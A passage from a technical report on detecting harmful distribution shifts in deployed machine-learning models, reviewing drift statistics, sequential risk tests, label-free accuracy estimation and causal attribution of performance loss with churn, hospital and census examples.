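Drift statistics measure the size of a change and not its effect, so an alert that fires only when the data has really changed could still be useless for finding harm. Suppose half of the churn service's customers have clear habits, and the model is right about 95% of them and 60% of the rest. Overall accuracy is then 77.5%. PSI is 0.17 whether the share with clear habits rises to 70% or falls to 30%, but accuracy rises to 84.5% in the first case and falls to 70.5% in the second.

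Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, found a similar mismatch with images of handwritten digits. Blurring a digit or drawing a zigzag across it looks worse to a person than moving it slightly, but moving it harmed their model the most.

### Why unlabelled data can't settle the question

In that example the two kinds of customers had known accuracies, and the team only had to count them. In general, a model's accuracy is

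accuracy = Σ P(x) · P(prediction is right | x)

where the sum runs over every combination of feature values x. Unlabelled data give the first factor, which is how common each kind of customer is. The second depends on how many customers of each kind really leave, or P(Y|X), and nothing in the features records that. Collecting ten times as many unlabelled rows would only measure P(X) more precisely.

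*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Suppose a team knows the joint distribution of features and labels in the old data, but only the distribution of features in the new data. It can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new data if and only if its assumptions about the shift leave just one possible P(Y|X) for that data.

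One direction follows from putting a known P(Y|X) into the formula above. For the other, suppose two versions of P(Y|X) are both compatible with the data. Take a model that predicts "leave" wherever the first version gives a higher chance of leaving than the second, and "stay" everywhere else. This model is more accurate if the first version is true than if the second is, so the data can't determine its accuracy. Some other models may be equally accurate under both versions, but a method meant to work for any model and any shift can't rely on this. Garg and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

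The 1,000 churn customers from the start of the report make this concrete. At first 100 of them have no recorded plays and 60% of those leave, compared with 5% of the other 900. Take a very simple model that predicts that silent customers will leave and all others will stay. Then the number with no recorded plays doubles to 200. At least three explanations fit:

| | Customers who leave | Wrong predictions | Accuracy |
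|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 105 | 85 | 91.5% |
| More customers stop listening | 160 | 120 | 88.0% |
| More customers decide to leave | 295 | 158 | 84.2% |
| A join fails for 100 active customers | 105 | 175 | 82.5% |

In the first explanation, *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) doesn't, so 60% of silent customers still leave. In the second, *label shift*, the outcome becomes more or less common, but the customers with each outcome behave as before. For example, a rival's offer may persuade more people to leave, and those people go quiet at the same rate as earlier leavers. Before the change, 57% of leavers were silent, compared with 4.5% of those who stayed. At those rates, 200 out of 1,000 customers would be silent only if about 295 were leavers. In the third explanation, nobody's behaviour has changed.

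The recorded feature is the same in the last three rows, so every drift statistic is the same too. Yet the number of customers about to leave could be 105 or 295. If the team makes no assumptions, the accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The team can estimate the model's current accuracy without new labels if it assumes how the data changed. Under covariate shift, it can take the old accuracy for each kind of customer and weight it by how common that kind is now, a method called *importance weighting*. This also requires that every kind of current customer was present in the old data. Label shift has its own version of the weights. The team can't tell from the unlabelled data which assumption is right, and the wrong one can give a worse estimate than assuming no change. In a churn simulation by Leest and colleagues, importance weighting misjudged the model's F1 score, a common measure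 of accuracy, by only 0.01 when behaviour had really changed. When a join had failed, it was off by 0.16, while assuming no change was off by 0.09.

Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit feature with this problem. A lender treats anyone with more than two credit enquiries in two months as high risk. A new lender then enters the market and looks up the whole population for marketing, so everyone has one more enquiry and seems riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. Burakov and Sudjianto illustrate lasting drift with loan data that also concern the number of credit enquiries. Their margin of error shows convincingly that the numbers changed from May 2020 onwards, but it can't show whether the applicants had changed or only the way enquiries accumulated, or whether predictions of default got worse.

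Garg and colleagues propose a practical method for estimating a model's accuracy from its confidence, but they state that it, like every other method, must fail on some distribution shifts.

### A test for harm that can run indefinitely

Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid the problem by using labels and testing for harm directly. They track *risk*, the average loss per prediction, which can simply be the share of wrong predictions. The team decides in advance how large an increase it will tolerate, and any shift that keeps risk within this margin counts as benign, however large the shift is. The test has four steps:

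1. Measure the model's risk on labelled reference data and calculate an upper bound U, a value that the true risk is unlikely to exceed.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, such as five percentage points.
3. As labels arrive from live use, keep calculating a lower bound L on the average risk since monitoring began.
4. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε.

Suppose the churn model gets 15% of 1,000 reference customers wrong. In simulations with a reference sample of this size, Podkopaev and Ramdas had to allow about 2.5 percentage points for random error, so U would be 17.5%. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm sounds once the team can be confident that the live error rate is above 22.5%.

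Step 3 is the difficult part because the team wants to check the bound every day. An ordinary statistical bound has the advertised error rate only if the team calculates it once, on a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. A team that runs an independent test every day at the 1% level has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas show the effect of repeated checking with an ordinary lower bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. When they recalculated it as data came in, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

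Podkopaev and Ramdas use a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability, however long the series gets. If the team allows a 2.5% chance of error for U and 2.5% for the whole series of L, the chance that the test ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds for any kind of shift, including one that is still going on. The main conditions are that the loss has a fixed maximum and that the observations are independent. A Bonferroni correction, which gives each successive check a smaller share of the error allowance, would also work. But it doesn't take into account that today's data are mostly yesterday's data plus a few rows, so its bounds are wider than necessary and real harm takes longer to detect.

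The guarantee covers only false alarms, and detection can be slow. In the example, confirming harm with a simple one-off bound would take about 330 labels if the live error rate had risen to 30%, and about 3,000 if it had risen to 25%. A bound that stays valid under constant checking requires more labels, although Podkopaev and Ramdas offset some of this increase with bounds that adapt to how much the errors vary.

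A long healthy period also delays the alarm, because L concerns the average risk since monitoring began. If the error rate is 10% for 300 days and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 100 days to reach 15%. To react faster, a team can start a new test every day and raise an alarm when any of them fires, but the guarantee is then much weaker. If each test is allowed a 1% chance of a false alarm, the guarantee is only that false alarms will be at least 100 days apart on average.

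The test also needs true labels for at least some predictions. These labels can arrive late, but that delays the alarm, by at least 37 days in the churn service. The alarm shows that predictions have got worse but does not identify the cause.

### Fewer labels, or none

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan adapted the test for data with no new labels in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024). They train a second model on old labelled data to predict where the original model makes large errors. It might learn, for example, that the churn model does badly on new subscribers with prepaid cards. They then choose a cut-off for its predictions that separates likely large errors from the rest, and track the share of live customers above it. An alarm sounds when this share rises too far above the old rate of large errors.

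The limit on false alarms now depends on the second model wrongly flagging no larger a share of all live predictions so far than it did of the old data. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that this condition always holds exactly, but they report only small violations in realistic tests. Even if it holds, it doesn't prevent missed faults. For example, if a rival's offer makes loyal-looking customers leave and no feature changes, the second model will flag the same share as before, and no alarm will sound. Garg and colleagues' result implies that some blind spot of this kind is unavoidable.

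Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that the assumptions behind label-free methods are difficult to validate. They keep a small number of true labels and let another model guess the rest. In the simplest version, the estimate is

risk = error by guessed labels, on unlabelled data + (true error − error by guessed labels), on labelled data

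Suppose the error rate calculated from guessed labels is 12% for 20,000 unlabelled customers. For 200 labelled customers, the guessed labels give a rate of 11%, but the true rate is 16%. The team adds this five-point difference to the 12% and gets a corrected estimate of 17%. This estimate is right on average even if the guesses are poor, though good guesses reduce the random error and so allow an earlier alarm. The false-alarm guarantee is the same as Podkopaev and Ramdas's and needs no assumption about the quality of the guesses.

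The method reduces the number of labels a team needs, but the labelled customers must come from the same period and the same population as the unlabelled ones. A bank can arrange this by having investigators check a random sample of today's card payments. The churn service still has to wait for its labels, because nobody can know on 1 June who will have renewed by 8 July.

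## Experiments on detecting harmful change without labels

Garg and colleagues proved that no label-free method can work for every kind of shift, but one might still work for most of the shifts that companies encounter. To find out, researchers run a method on labeled data without giving it the labels, then use the labels to check its results. Some methods only detect that the data have changed, while others estimate the model's current accuracy.

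### Which changes a detector notices

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting changed data on two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects and animals. Each image consists of hundreds or thousands of pixel values, so most of the methods first reduce it to a short list of numbers. One option is to use the outputs of the model already in service. A digit classifier, for example, returns ten probabilities for each image, one per digit. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can compare the distribution of each probability in old and new images, with a Bonferroni correction for running ten tests. Another method trains a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. If that classifier does better than guessing, the data have changed.

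Rabanser and colleagues then created shifts of known size. They added noise to the new images, rotated and enlarged them, removed many images of one class, or made small changes designed to fool the classifier. They applied most of these shifts at several strengths and to 10%, 50% or all of the images.

| Share of shifts detected | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |
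| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The model's own probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The same, small shifts only | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| The same, large shifts only | 82% | 96% | 100% |

The model's own probabilities worked best, and every company with a deployed model already has them. But small shifts were hard to detect even with 10,000 images. Removing images of one class is probably the shift most like an ordinary change in a company's customers. The best method detected it in only 7% of tests with 200 images and 70% with 10,000.

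This method relies on every important change showing up in the model's outputs, so it misses concept drift that leaves the features, and therefore the scores, unchanged.

The ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere. The 2024 survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* describes experiments by Koch and colleagues in which classifier-based tests clearly beat the alternatives. Sample size could explain part of the disagreement, since the second classifier in *Failing Loudly* did badly with 100 images or fewer but caught up as the sample grew.

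Some of the detected shifts did no harm. When Rabanser and colleagues compared photographs of objects from one side with photographs from the other, the tests found an obvious shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests also found a shift between the official training and test images of the digits, which are supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, but this made no practical difference.

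To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues take the images that the second classifier rates as most likely to be new, get their true labels, and check the model's accuracy on them. This requires labels for only a hundredth or a thousandth of the images. The method works for photographs, which a person can label the same day, but not for churn predictions, which nobody can label early. It may also exaggerate the harm, because the model is likely to be less accurate on the strangest images than on the whole batch.

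### Shifts in real hospitals

COVID-19 let researchers test drift detection on a large, real shift instead of a simulated one. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. Their model checked for 14 kinds of finding, such as pneumonia. They compared samples of 500 images from different months, using both a compressed version of each image and the model's outputs. The detector picked up the first wave of COVID-19 after some delay, but the model's AUC hardly changed.

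Kore and colleagues rightly conclude that measuring performance is a poor way to detect drift, but most teams want to detect poor performance. In this study, a drift alert would have pointed to a shift with no measured harm. However, the labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports, so a change in how doctors wrote during the pandemic could have hidden some errors. The average AUC could also hide a decline for one diagnosis. In simulated shifts, scores for individual diagnoses moved more than the averages did, but they were also very noisy.

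In those simulations, Kore and colleagues filled part of a sample of 4,000 images with one type of patient. The combined detector detected the change when extra patients aged 18 to 35 made up 5% of the sample, but extra patients over 65 had to make up 30%. The researchers could not explain this difference between age groups. The detector caught extra male patients only when they made up 40% of the sample, and it missed them when the sample had only 500 images. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

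Kore and colleagues give a good reason to monitor the data even when a hospital checks some labels. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month to match its usual patient mix. It will measure an error rate of 11%. If the patient mix reverses, the real error rate rises to 19%, but the hospital will still measure 11% because it is still checking 90 men and 10 women. A drift alert would show that the sample no longer matches the patients.

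Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model uses 91 features, such as laboratory results, to predict whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. They tested several detectors on artificial noise and swapped features, and chose one that compares the model's outputs. They then applied it to real differences between groups and periods.

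The detector found a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered certain blood tests. It found none between men and women, and none when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage. It also found none when Subasri and colleagues compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, presumably because averaging over a longer period diluted the change. A 14-day window did show a shift in April 2020.

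Comparison with labels then showed that the detected shifts were accompanied by worse predictions for at least some patients. After the changes in blood tests, AUC fell by 0.12 for people with respiratory diseases. When a model was moved from community to academic hospitals, AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients, AUC rose by 0.07 but another measure of accuracy fell sharply. The detector raises the same alert in all these cases, so the hospitals could not have used it to identify which patients were affected or whether predictions had become better or worse.

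Subasri and colleagues also report that retraining the model after each alert raised AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with not retraining it. This is hard to believe because AUC cannot exceed 1, so the model without retraining would have had to score 0.56 or less, barely better than guessing. It had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the groups of diseases they list.

### An alert about a change that cannot matter

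It is difficult to prove that a shift in real data is harmless, so Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) constructed a harmless one in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They used two public neural networks that look for diseases in chest X-rays. Each network turns an image into 1,024 internal numbers, and its last layer calculates weighted sums of these numbers to produce the outputs. Some changes to the numbers cancel out in the sums. For example, if an output is a + b, adding 5 to a and subtracting 5 from b leaves it the same. Badea and colleagues shifted the internal numbers of every image so that all 18 outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places.

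A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six versions of this test, while a monitor of the outputs for the five diseases under study raised none. Both measurements were accurate, but an engineer who took the first monitor's alarms as a sign of bad predictions would have been wrong in all six versions.

Badea and colleagues then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the brightness. The internal monitor fired in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. They measured harm as the rise in the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). To see which signal predicts harm, they learned the relation between each signal and this rise from nine kinds of alteration on one network, then tested it on the tenth kind on the other network. The change in the average predicted probability did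 best, with a typical error of 0.0068. The internal signals did no better than always guessing the average harm, which gave an error of 0.0148.

Measuring harm by AUC reversed the order. The change in average probability now predicted harm 63% worse than guessing the average, while the best internal signal predicted it 43% better. This makes some sense, because if every probability rises by a similar amount, the Brier score can get much worse while the ranking, and therefore the AUC, stays the same. So a team has to decide which kind of harm it cares about before it chooses a monitor. It also needs labels from earlier shifts to estimate the amount of harm from the size of a signal.

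Both networks fell below the minimum AUC of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had set before the experiment. They then repeated the test on two newer networks that met this minimum, and again only the internal monitor reacted to the harmless shift.

### Weighting old accuracy by the current mix

An estimate of current accuracy would be more useful than an alert, because it comes in units that a manager can act on. The simplest method is the importance weighting described in the previous section. Shankar and Parameswaran give an example from their model of taxi tips. Suppose the model was right about 80% of past rides in the Financial District and 50% of those in Midtown. Today there are 100 rides in the Financial District and 500 in Midtown. The estimated accuracy is

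(100 × 0.8 + 500 × 0.5) / 600 = 55%

This assumes that the model is still right for 80% of rides in one district and 50% in the other. In a recession both figures may fall, but the estimate stays at 55% as long as the mix of rides stays the same.

Shankar and Parameswaran suggest measuring each group's accuracy on the training data. Using labelled rides that weren't used for training would be safer, because a random forest, the type of model in their example, often gets nearly all its training examples right.

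Choosing the groups is also difficult. Dividing rides into two districts may be too crude if the model does badly only at night. But splitting them by district, hour, number of passengers and so on soon produces groups with no past rides, and therefore no known accuracy. Twenty yes-or-no features already give more than a million possible groups.

A common solution is to train a classifier to distinguish past rides from current ones, like the second classifier in the image experiments. If there are equally many of both, and the classifier gives a past ride a probability h of being current, its weight is

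w = h / (1 − h)

A past ride with h = 0.8 therefore counts four times, and one with h = 0.2 counts as a quarter of a ride. This method doesn't require anyone to choose groups, but the weights can become extreme. If a handful of past rides get weights in the hundreds, the estimate depends on whether the model was right about those few.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Another approach uses the scores themselves. If a model is well calibrated, a prediction that a customer with a score of 0.6 will leave is right 60% of the time, and a prediction that one with a score of 0.1 will stay is right 90% of the time. For 900 customers at 0.1 and 100 at 0.6, as in the earlier example of calibration, the expected accuracy is

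(900 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.6) / 1,000 = 87%

If 300 customers score 0.6 next month and 700 score 0.1, the estimate falls to 81%. The same calculation gives the expected number of false alarms and missed leavers, so it can be used to estimate any measure that depends on them.

Garg and colleagues also use confidence, but their method doesn't require the scores to be true probabilities. If the model was right about 87% of the old data, the method finds the level of confidence that 87% of the old predictions exceeded. The share of new predictions above that level is the estimate of current accuracy.

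Both versions assume that confidence means the same as it did before. In the earlier example, the improved catalogue halved every customer's risk of leaving. The calculation above would still give an accuracy of 87%, which is close to the true 88.5% only by luck. It would also estimate that 60% of offers go to people who would otherwise leave, when the true figure is 30%.

Confidence scores can also mislead when customers are unlike any the model has seen, because the model may assign high confidence to a wrong answer. *Distance Matters for Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* proposes measuring how far each new case lies from the expected data and flagging those that are too far away, which improved estimates of the model's performance.

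### A large test on census data

Calibration can break even under covariate shift, where each kind of customer behaves as before but the mix of customers changes. Suppose the churn model gives a score of 0.6 to equal numbers of new and long-standing subscribers. If 80% of the new subscribers and 40% of the long-standing ones leave, 60% leave overall, which matches the score. If new subscribers grow to three-quarters of the customers with that score, 70% will leave, and the score of 0.6 will be too low.

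Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, correct for this by combining the two approaches in a method called PAPE:

1. Train a classifier to distinguish old customers from current ones, and convert its output into weights, as in importance weighting.
2. Use the weighted old data, which have labels, to work out what each score means for the current mix of customers. In the example, a score of 0.6 now means 70%.
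3. Apply the corrected probabilities to the current predictions and calculate the expected accuracy, AUC or other measure.

The correction is used only for monitoring, so the model's own scores and decisions stay the same.

Researchers tested PAPE on US census data from all 50 states, using five prediction tasks, including whether a person is employed or has a high income. They trained five common types of model on data from 2015, used 2016 data as the labelled reference, and estimated performance in 2017 and 2018 in batches of 2,000 people. After removing small datasets and models worse than guessing, they had 959 combinations of model and dataset, and 36,557 batches.

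The errors below are given in standard errors, the amount by which measured performance typically varies between batches by chance. For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. Even an estimate equal to the model's true accuracy would differ from a batch's measured accuracy by about 0.8 standard errors on average, because the measured accuracy depends partly on chance.

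| Method | Accuracy | AUC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Confidence threshold (Garg and colleagues) | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Calibrated confidence | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

PAPE was the best method on every measure, but simpler methods achieved much of the same improvement. For accuracy, importance weighting closed about 71% of the gap between assuming no change (1.62) and the practical limit (0.8), and PAPE closed about 79%. PAPE's advantage was larger when performance had changed a lot, which is when a team most needs the estimate. For small changes, assuming no change was accurate enough. Two other methods, not shown in the table, estimated accuracy less well than assuming no change. The confidence threshold may look worse than it is, because Garg and colleagues designed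 it only for accuracy and Białek and colleagues had to adapt it for the other two measures.

This is stronger evidence than a test on artificially damaged images, because the shifts are real and numerous. But they are also favourable. The census questions change little from year to year, so a pipeline change is unlikely, and two years is a short time for the relation between, say, education and income to change. Three of the four researchers worked at NannyML, a company that sells monitoring software, and they implemented the competing methods themselves.

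In a smaller test, Białek and colleagues used eight datasets with stronger shifts that might not satisfy their assumption. PAPE still did best, but its error in estimating accuracy was 1.52, only about 28% lower than the 2.11 from assuming no change.

PAPE has several acknowledged limitations. It cannot detect a change in P(Y|X), such as the one caused by the improved catalogue. It also has no basis for an estimate if some current customers resemble nobody in the old data. It works best with few features, because the weights become harder to estimate as features are added. The census tasks have only about 10 to 20 features each.

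### Other assumptions about what has changed

Some methods allow the outcomes to change too, provided the change is limited in another way. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) assumes that only the labels and a few features shift together, and that everything else keeps its usual relation to them. For example, more customers might leave and more customers might be young, but young customers who leave would still listen and pay as such customers did before. Its method, SEES, also identifies the features that shifted, which helps with diagnosis. SEES would fail if a broken source table altered 50 features at once.

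Even when only a few features shift, estimates can be poor. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) compares a new method with SEES and other existing methods on linear models with shifts of this kind. The older methods struggled most when performance had changed a lot. The new method scored 0.848 on a measure of how well each method detects a change in performance, while the others scored about 0.14. The result is impressive, but the researchers chose shifts that fit their method's assumption, which no team can check on its own unlabelled data.

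Another possibility is to assume that the change is slow. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) follows the data through many small steps and requests a few labels when its estimate of the model's performance becomes too uncertain. One test uses two crescent-shaped groups of points that rotate by 2 degrees at a time, up to 200 degrees. This is hard for a method that compares only the first and last batches. If the crescents turn about their common centre, each one lies where the other began after half a turn, so the features look much as they did at the start but the model is wrong about nearly every point. Following the rotation step by step gave the best estimate of the methods tested. This approach does not suit sudden changes, such as a join that fails overnight, because there are no small steps to follow.

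Leest and colleagues simulated a join failure that made importance weighting give misleading estimates. They point out that researchers have mostly studied these estimators under strong assumptions about where a change comes from.

### Benchmarks that compare drift detectors

Several benchmarks from 2026 run many drift detectors on the same data. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses seven datasets and four types of change, both sudden and gradual. Two of its detectors, ABCD(X) and STUDD, work without current labels. They did reasonably well when the features changed and poorly when only the labels changed, as the theory predicts.

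Detectors that use labels also have problems. Many monitor the model's errors as they happen and raise an alarm when the pattern changes. *What Changed?* (2026) first tests such detectors with their default settings, then looks for a setting at which each one raises no false alarms on stable data. Comparing them at such settings is fairer, because a detector that fires constantly will also catch every real change. Two well-known methods, DDM and EDDM, raised false alarms at every setting tried. A third, Page–Hinkley, avoided them only at a setting where it missed every real change in one of the standard artificial datasets.

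All the adjusted error detectors also fired when P(X) changed and P(Y|X) did not. *What Changed?* counts this as a mistake because it treats an alarm as a sign that the model needs retraining. That seems a little harsh, because if more customers arrive whose outcomes are hard to predict, the model does make more errors, and a team would want to know this even if retraining could not reduce them.

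The scores in such benchmarks also depend on how researchers count alarms, according to *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026). Suppose a fault begins on day 10 and a detector fires on days 12, 15 and 40. If the benchmark accepts alarms within a week and counts repeats as errors, only the first alarm is correct. If it accepts alarms for a month and allows repeats, all three are correct. Benchmarks often don't state these rules clearly, and a detector can score higher under one benchmark's rules than under another's with the same alarms.

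### From planted shifts to a live system

When researchers plant a shift in the data, they know when it began, how large it is and what it affects, so they can count the shifts a detector misses. A company can almost never do this. If a detector can't find heavy noise in 1,000 images, there is little reason to try it on subtler shifts.

But the researchers also decide how often harm occurs, which strongly affects alert precision. If half the shifts in an experiment are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful shifts and fires on 10% of harmless ones will be correct in 90% of its alerts. In the earlier example of a live service with harmful faults on 2% of days, only about 16% of the same monitor's alerts were correct.

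Some tests use changes already known to be harmful. *CheXstray* (2022) describes a monitoring system for chest X-rays that aims to detect drift large enough to risk degrading the model. Some of its tests added images on which the model was known to perform poorly. This is a reasonable way to check that the system reacts at all, but it can't show how the system would respond to the many harmless changes in an ordinary month.

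Experiments on real shifts avoid artificially damaged data, but researchers choose those shifts because something notable happened, such as the pandemic, whose effect on hospitals was already well known. Less noticeable changes, such as a payment code that changes meaning in an ordinary week, are much harder to find and study.

Methods based on weights have a further problem when a model has thousands of features. Some features only increase over time, such as the number of days since the service launched or the app's version number. A classifier can use them to tell every current customer from every old one, so the old data get almost no weight and can't support an estimate. An engineer can remove these features, but finding them all among thousands is difficult, and removing one that matters to the outcome biases the estimate. Weighting by the model's score alone avoids this problem but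 can't correct for differences between customers who share a score, like the new and long-standing subscribers above.

Live data also arrive in sequence, and today's customers are mostly the same people as yesterday's, but the tests in *Failing Loudly* treat each sample as independent. Rabanser and colleagues leave adapting the tests to live streams as an open problem.

It is sensible to test a method on a system's own past data before using it live. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a simulation study with images of the retina, recommends this. The churn service could replay the last two years, use the method to estimate accuracy for each week, and compare the estimates with the labels that arrived later. This would test the method on the service's real features, seasonal patterns and usual number of harmless changes. It would probably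 show how often the method raises a false alarm, but two years may contain only two or three serious faults, too few to show how many it would miss.

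## Experiments on tracing a change to its cause

When engineers in the focus groups thought a model had got worse, they mostly looked for the cause by working backwards through the pipeline by hand. Researchers have tried to speed this up by calculating how much each possible cause contributed to a change, and by letting a language model search a company's tables and logs.

### Dividing a change between two causes

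The simple churn model described earlier predicts that only silent customers will leave. At first, 100 of the 1,000 customers are silent, and 60% of them leave, compared with 5% of active customers. Then, in the same month, another 100 customers become silent and a rival's offer raises the share of active customers who leave from 5% to 15%.

| | Customers who leave | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
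| Neither change | 105 | 85 |
| Only the extra silence | 160 | 120 |
| Only the rival's offer | 195 | 175 |
| Both | 240 | 200 |

The model now makes 115 more mistakes. If the team adds the silence before the offer, the silence accounts for 35 of them and the offer for 80. If the team adds the offer first, the silence accounts for 25 and the offer for 90. The split depends on the order because the offer affects only active customers, and fewer remain once 100 have gone silent.

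Neither order is more correct. A *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, is a cause's average contribution over all possible orders. Here the silence accounts for (35 + 25)/2 = 30 mistakes and the offer for (80 + 90)/2 = 85, which add up to 115. The number of combinations to evaluate grows from 1,024 for ten causes to over a billion for thirty, so researchers use approximations when there are many causes.

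Filling in the two middle rows is harder than the averaging. No observed month had only one of the changes, so a method has to estimate what would have happened in such a month.

### Attributing a changed distribution

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, make this estimate with a *causal graph*, a diagram in which an arrow from listening to leaving means that listening directly affects leaving. Each variable has a *mechanism*, which is its distribution given the variables that point to it. The churn example has two mechanisms: how common silence is, P(X), and how likely customers with a given level of listening are to leave, P(Y|X). The method has four steps:

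1. Draw the graph, using expert knowledge and statistical tests.
2. Estimate each mechanism separately from the old and the new data.
3. Test whether each mechanism has really changed, and give the unchanged ones a contribution of zero. Otherwise random differences between the samples would get some of the blame.
4. Swap new mechanisms for old ones in every combination, calculate the quantity of interest each time, and take Shapley values.

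This attributes 50 of the 135 extra leavers in the example to the silence and 85 to the offer. The quantity can also be the model's average score, in which case the team doesn't need labels.

Budhathoki and colleagues simulated systems of two to five variables and shifted some of the averages by a known amount. When they estimated the mechanisms by linear regression, which matched how they generated the data, the results were close to the truth for shifts of every size. With boosted trees, a more flexible method, the errors grew as the shifts got larger. This is a little worrying, because a team with real data doesn't know which form of model is right.

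They also used 30,718 records from the 1994 US census to study why more men than women had high incomes. Their graph had three variables, with education affecting occupation and both affecting income. Nearly all of the difference came from the mechanism for occupation, meaning that men and women with the same education had different jobs. This result is plausible, but there is no known answer to compare it with. The analysis also has to attribute any other difference between men and women, such as working hours, to one of the three variables.

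The method's main weakness is that it depends on a correct graph. Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge that the Shapley values can't be identified from the data unless the graph can, and they leave the effect of a wrong graph to later research. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026), which builds on their method, still describes that method as starting from a correctly assumed graph.

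### Attributing a loss of performance

A cause can change the data a lot without making the model much worse. In the example, the extra silence accounts for 37% of the extra leavers but only 26% of the extra mistakes. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, therefore swap mechanisms in the same way but measure the effect on the model's error. Their method needs the model, a causal graph and labelled data from both periods.

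The team fills in the middle rows by reweighting old cases. To simulate a month with only the extra silence, it counts each silent customer from the old data twice and each active one 8/9 times. To simulate a month with only the rival's offer, it counts each active customer who left three times, because the share leaving rose from 5% to 15%, and each one who stayed slightly less than once. With many features, the team gets the weights from classifiers trained to tell old cases from new ones. The method needs new labels because the team can't calculate the factor of three until it knows who left in the new period.

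Zhang and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on data from four hospitals in the US Midwest and applied it to four in the South, where they used only 250 labelled patients. They had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data to make the two regions differ more in age. The Brier score got worse by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older Midwestern patients and retraining recovered 36.6% of the lost performance. This worked better than retraining on the Southern patients alone or on both regions combined, probably because 250 patients are too few to learn much from.

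This is good evidence that attribution can help find a useful repair, although the researchers introduced part of the age difference. Nobody knows age's true share of the loss, so the 29.5% can't be checked. On artificial data with a known answer, the method identified the right mechanisms.

The attribution also depends on the causal graph. Customers may stop listening and then leave because they no longer get anything for their money, or they may decide to leave and then stop listening. Zhang and colleagues show that the two causal directions can produce exactly the same loss of performance but require different attributions, and that observed data generally can't show which is right. In one simulation, they changed only P(Y|X) and then gave the method a graph with the arrow reversed. The method attributed the loss to two mechanisms instead of only the one that had changed.

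### Changed features or changed outcomes

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid the graph by estimating only how much of the loss in performance comes from a different mix of customers and how much comes from customers with the same features behaving differently. They need labelled data from both periods, but only enough new labels to evaluate a model, not to train one.

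1. Train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones by their features. Call its estimated probability that a case is new h.
2. Give each old case the weight h and each new case the weight 1 − h (for samples of equal size). Cases that are typical of only one period then count for little, and the two weighted samples have a similar mix.
3. Compare the model's error on the two weighted samples. The difference is the part due to changed outcomes.
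4. Attribute the rest to changed features. One part comes from familiar cases that are hard to predict and have become more common, and another from cases that were rare or absent in the old data.

These weights stay between 0 and 1, unlike those in importance weighting, so a few cases are much less likely to dominate the result. In the worked example, the method attributes 29 extra mistakes to changed features and 86 to changed outcomes, almost the same as the Shapley values.

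The main tests use census data to predict whether a person has a job. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Planted problem | Familiar but hard cases | Changed outcomes | Rare or unseen cases | Repair, and accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without education data moves from West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education: 61% to 70% |
| Training data only on people up to 25 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data on all ages: 66% to 73% |
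| Training data with too many people up to 25 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the old data: 69% to 80% |

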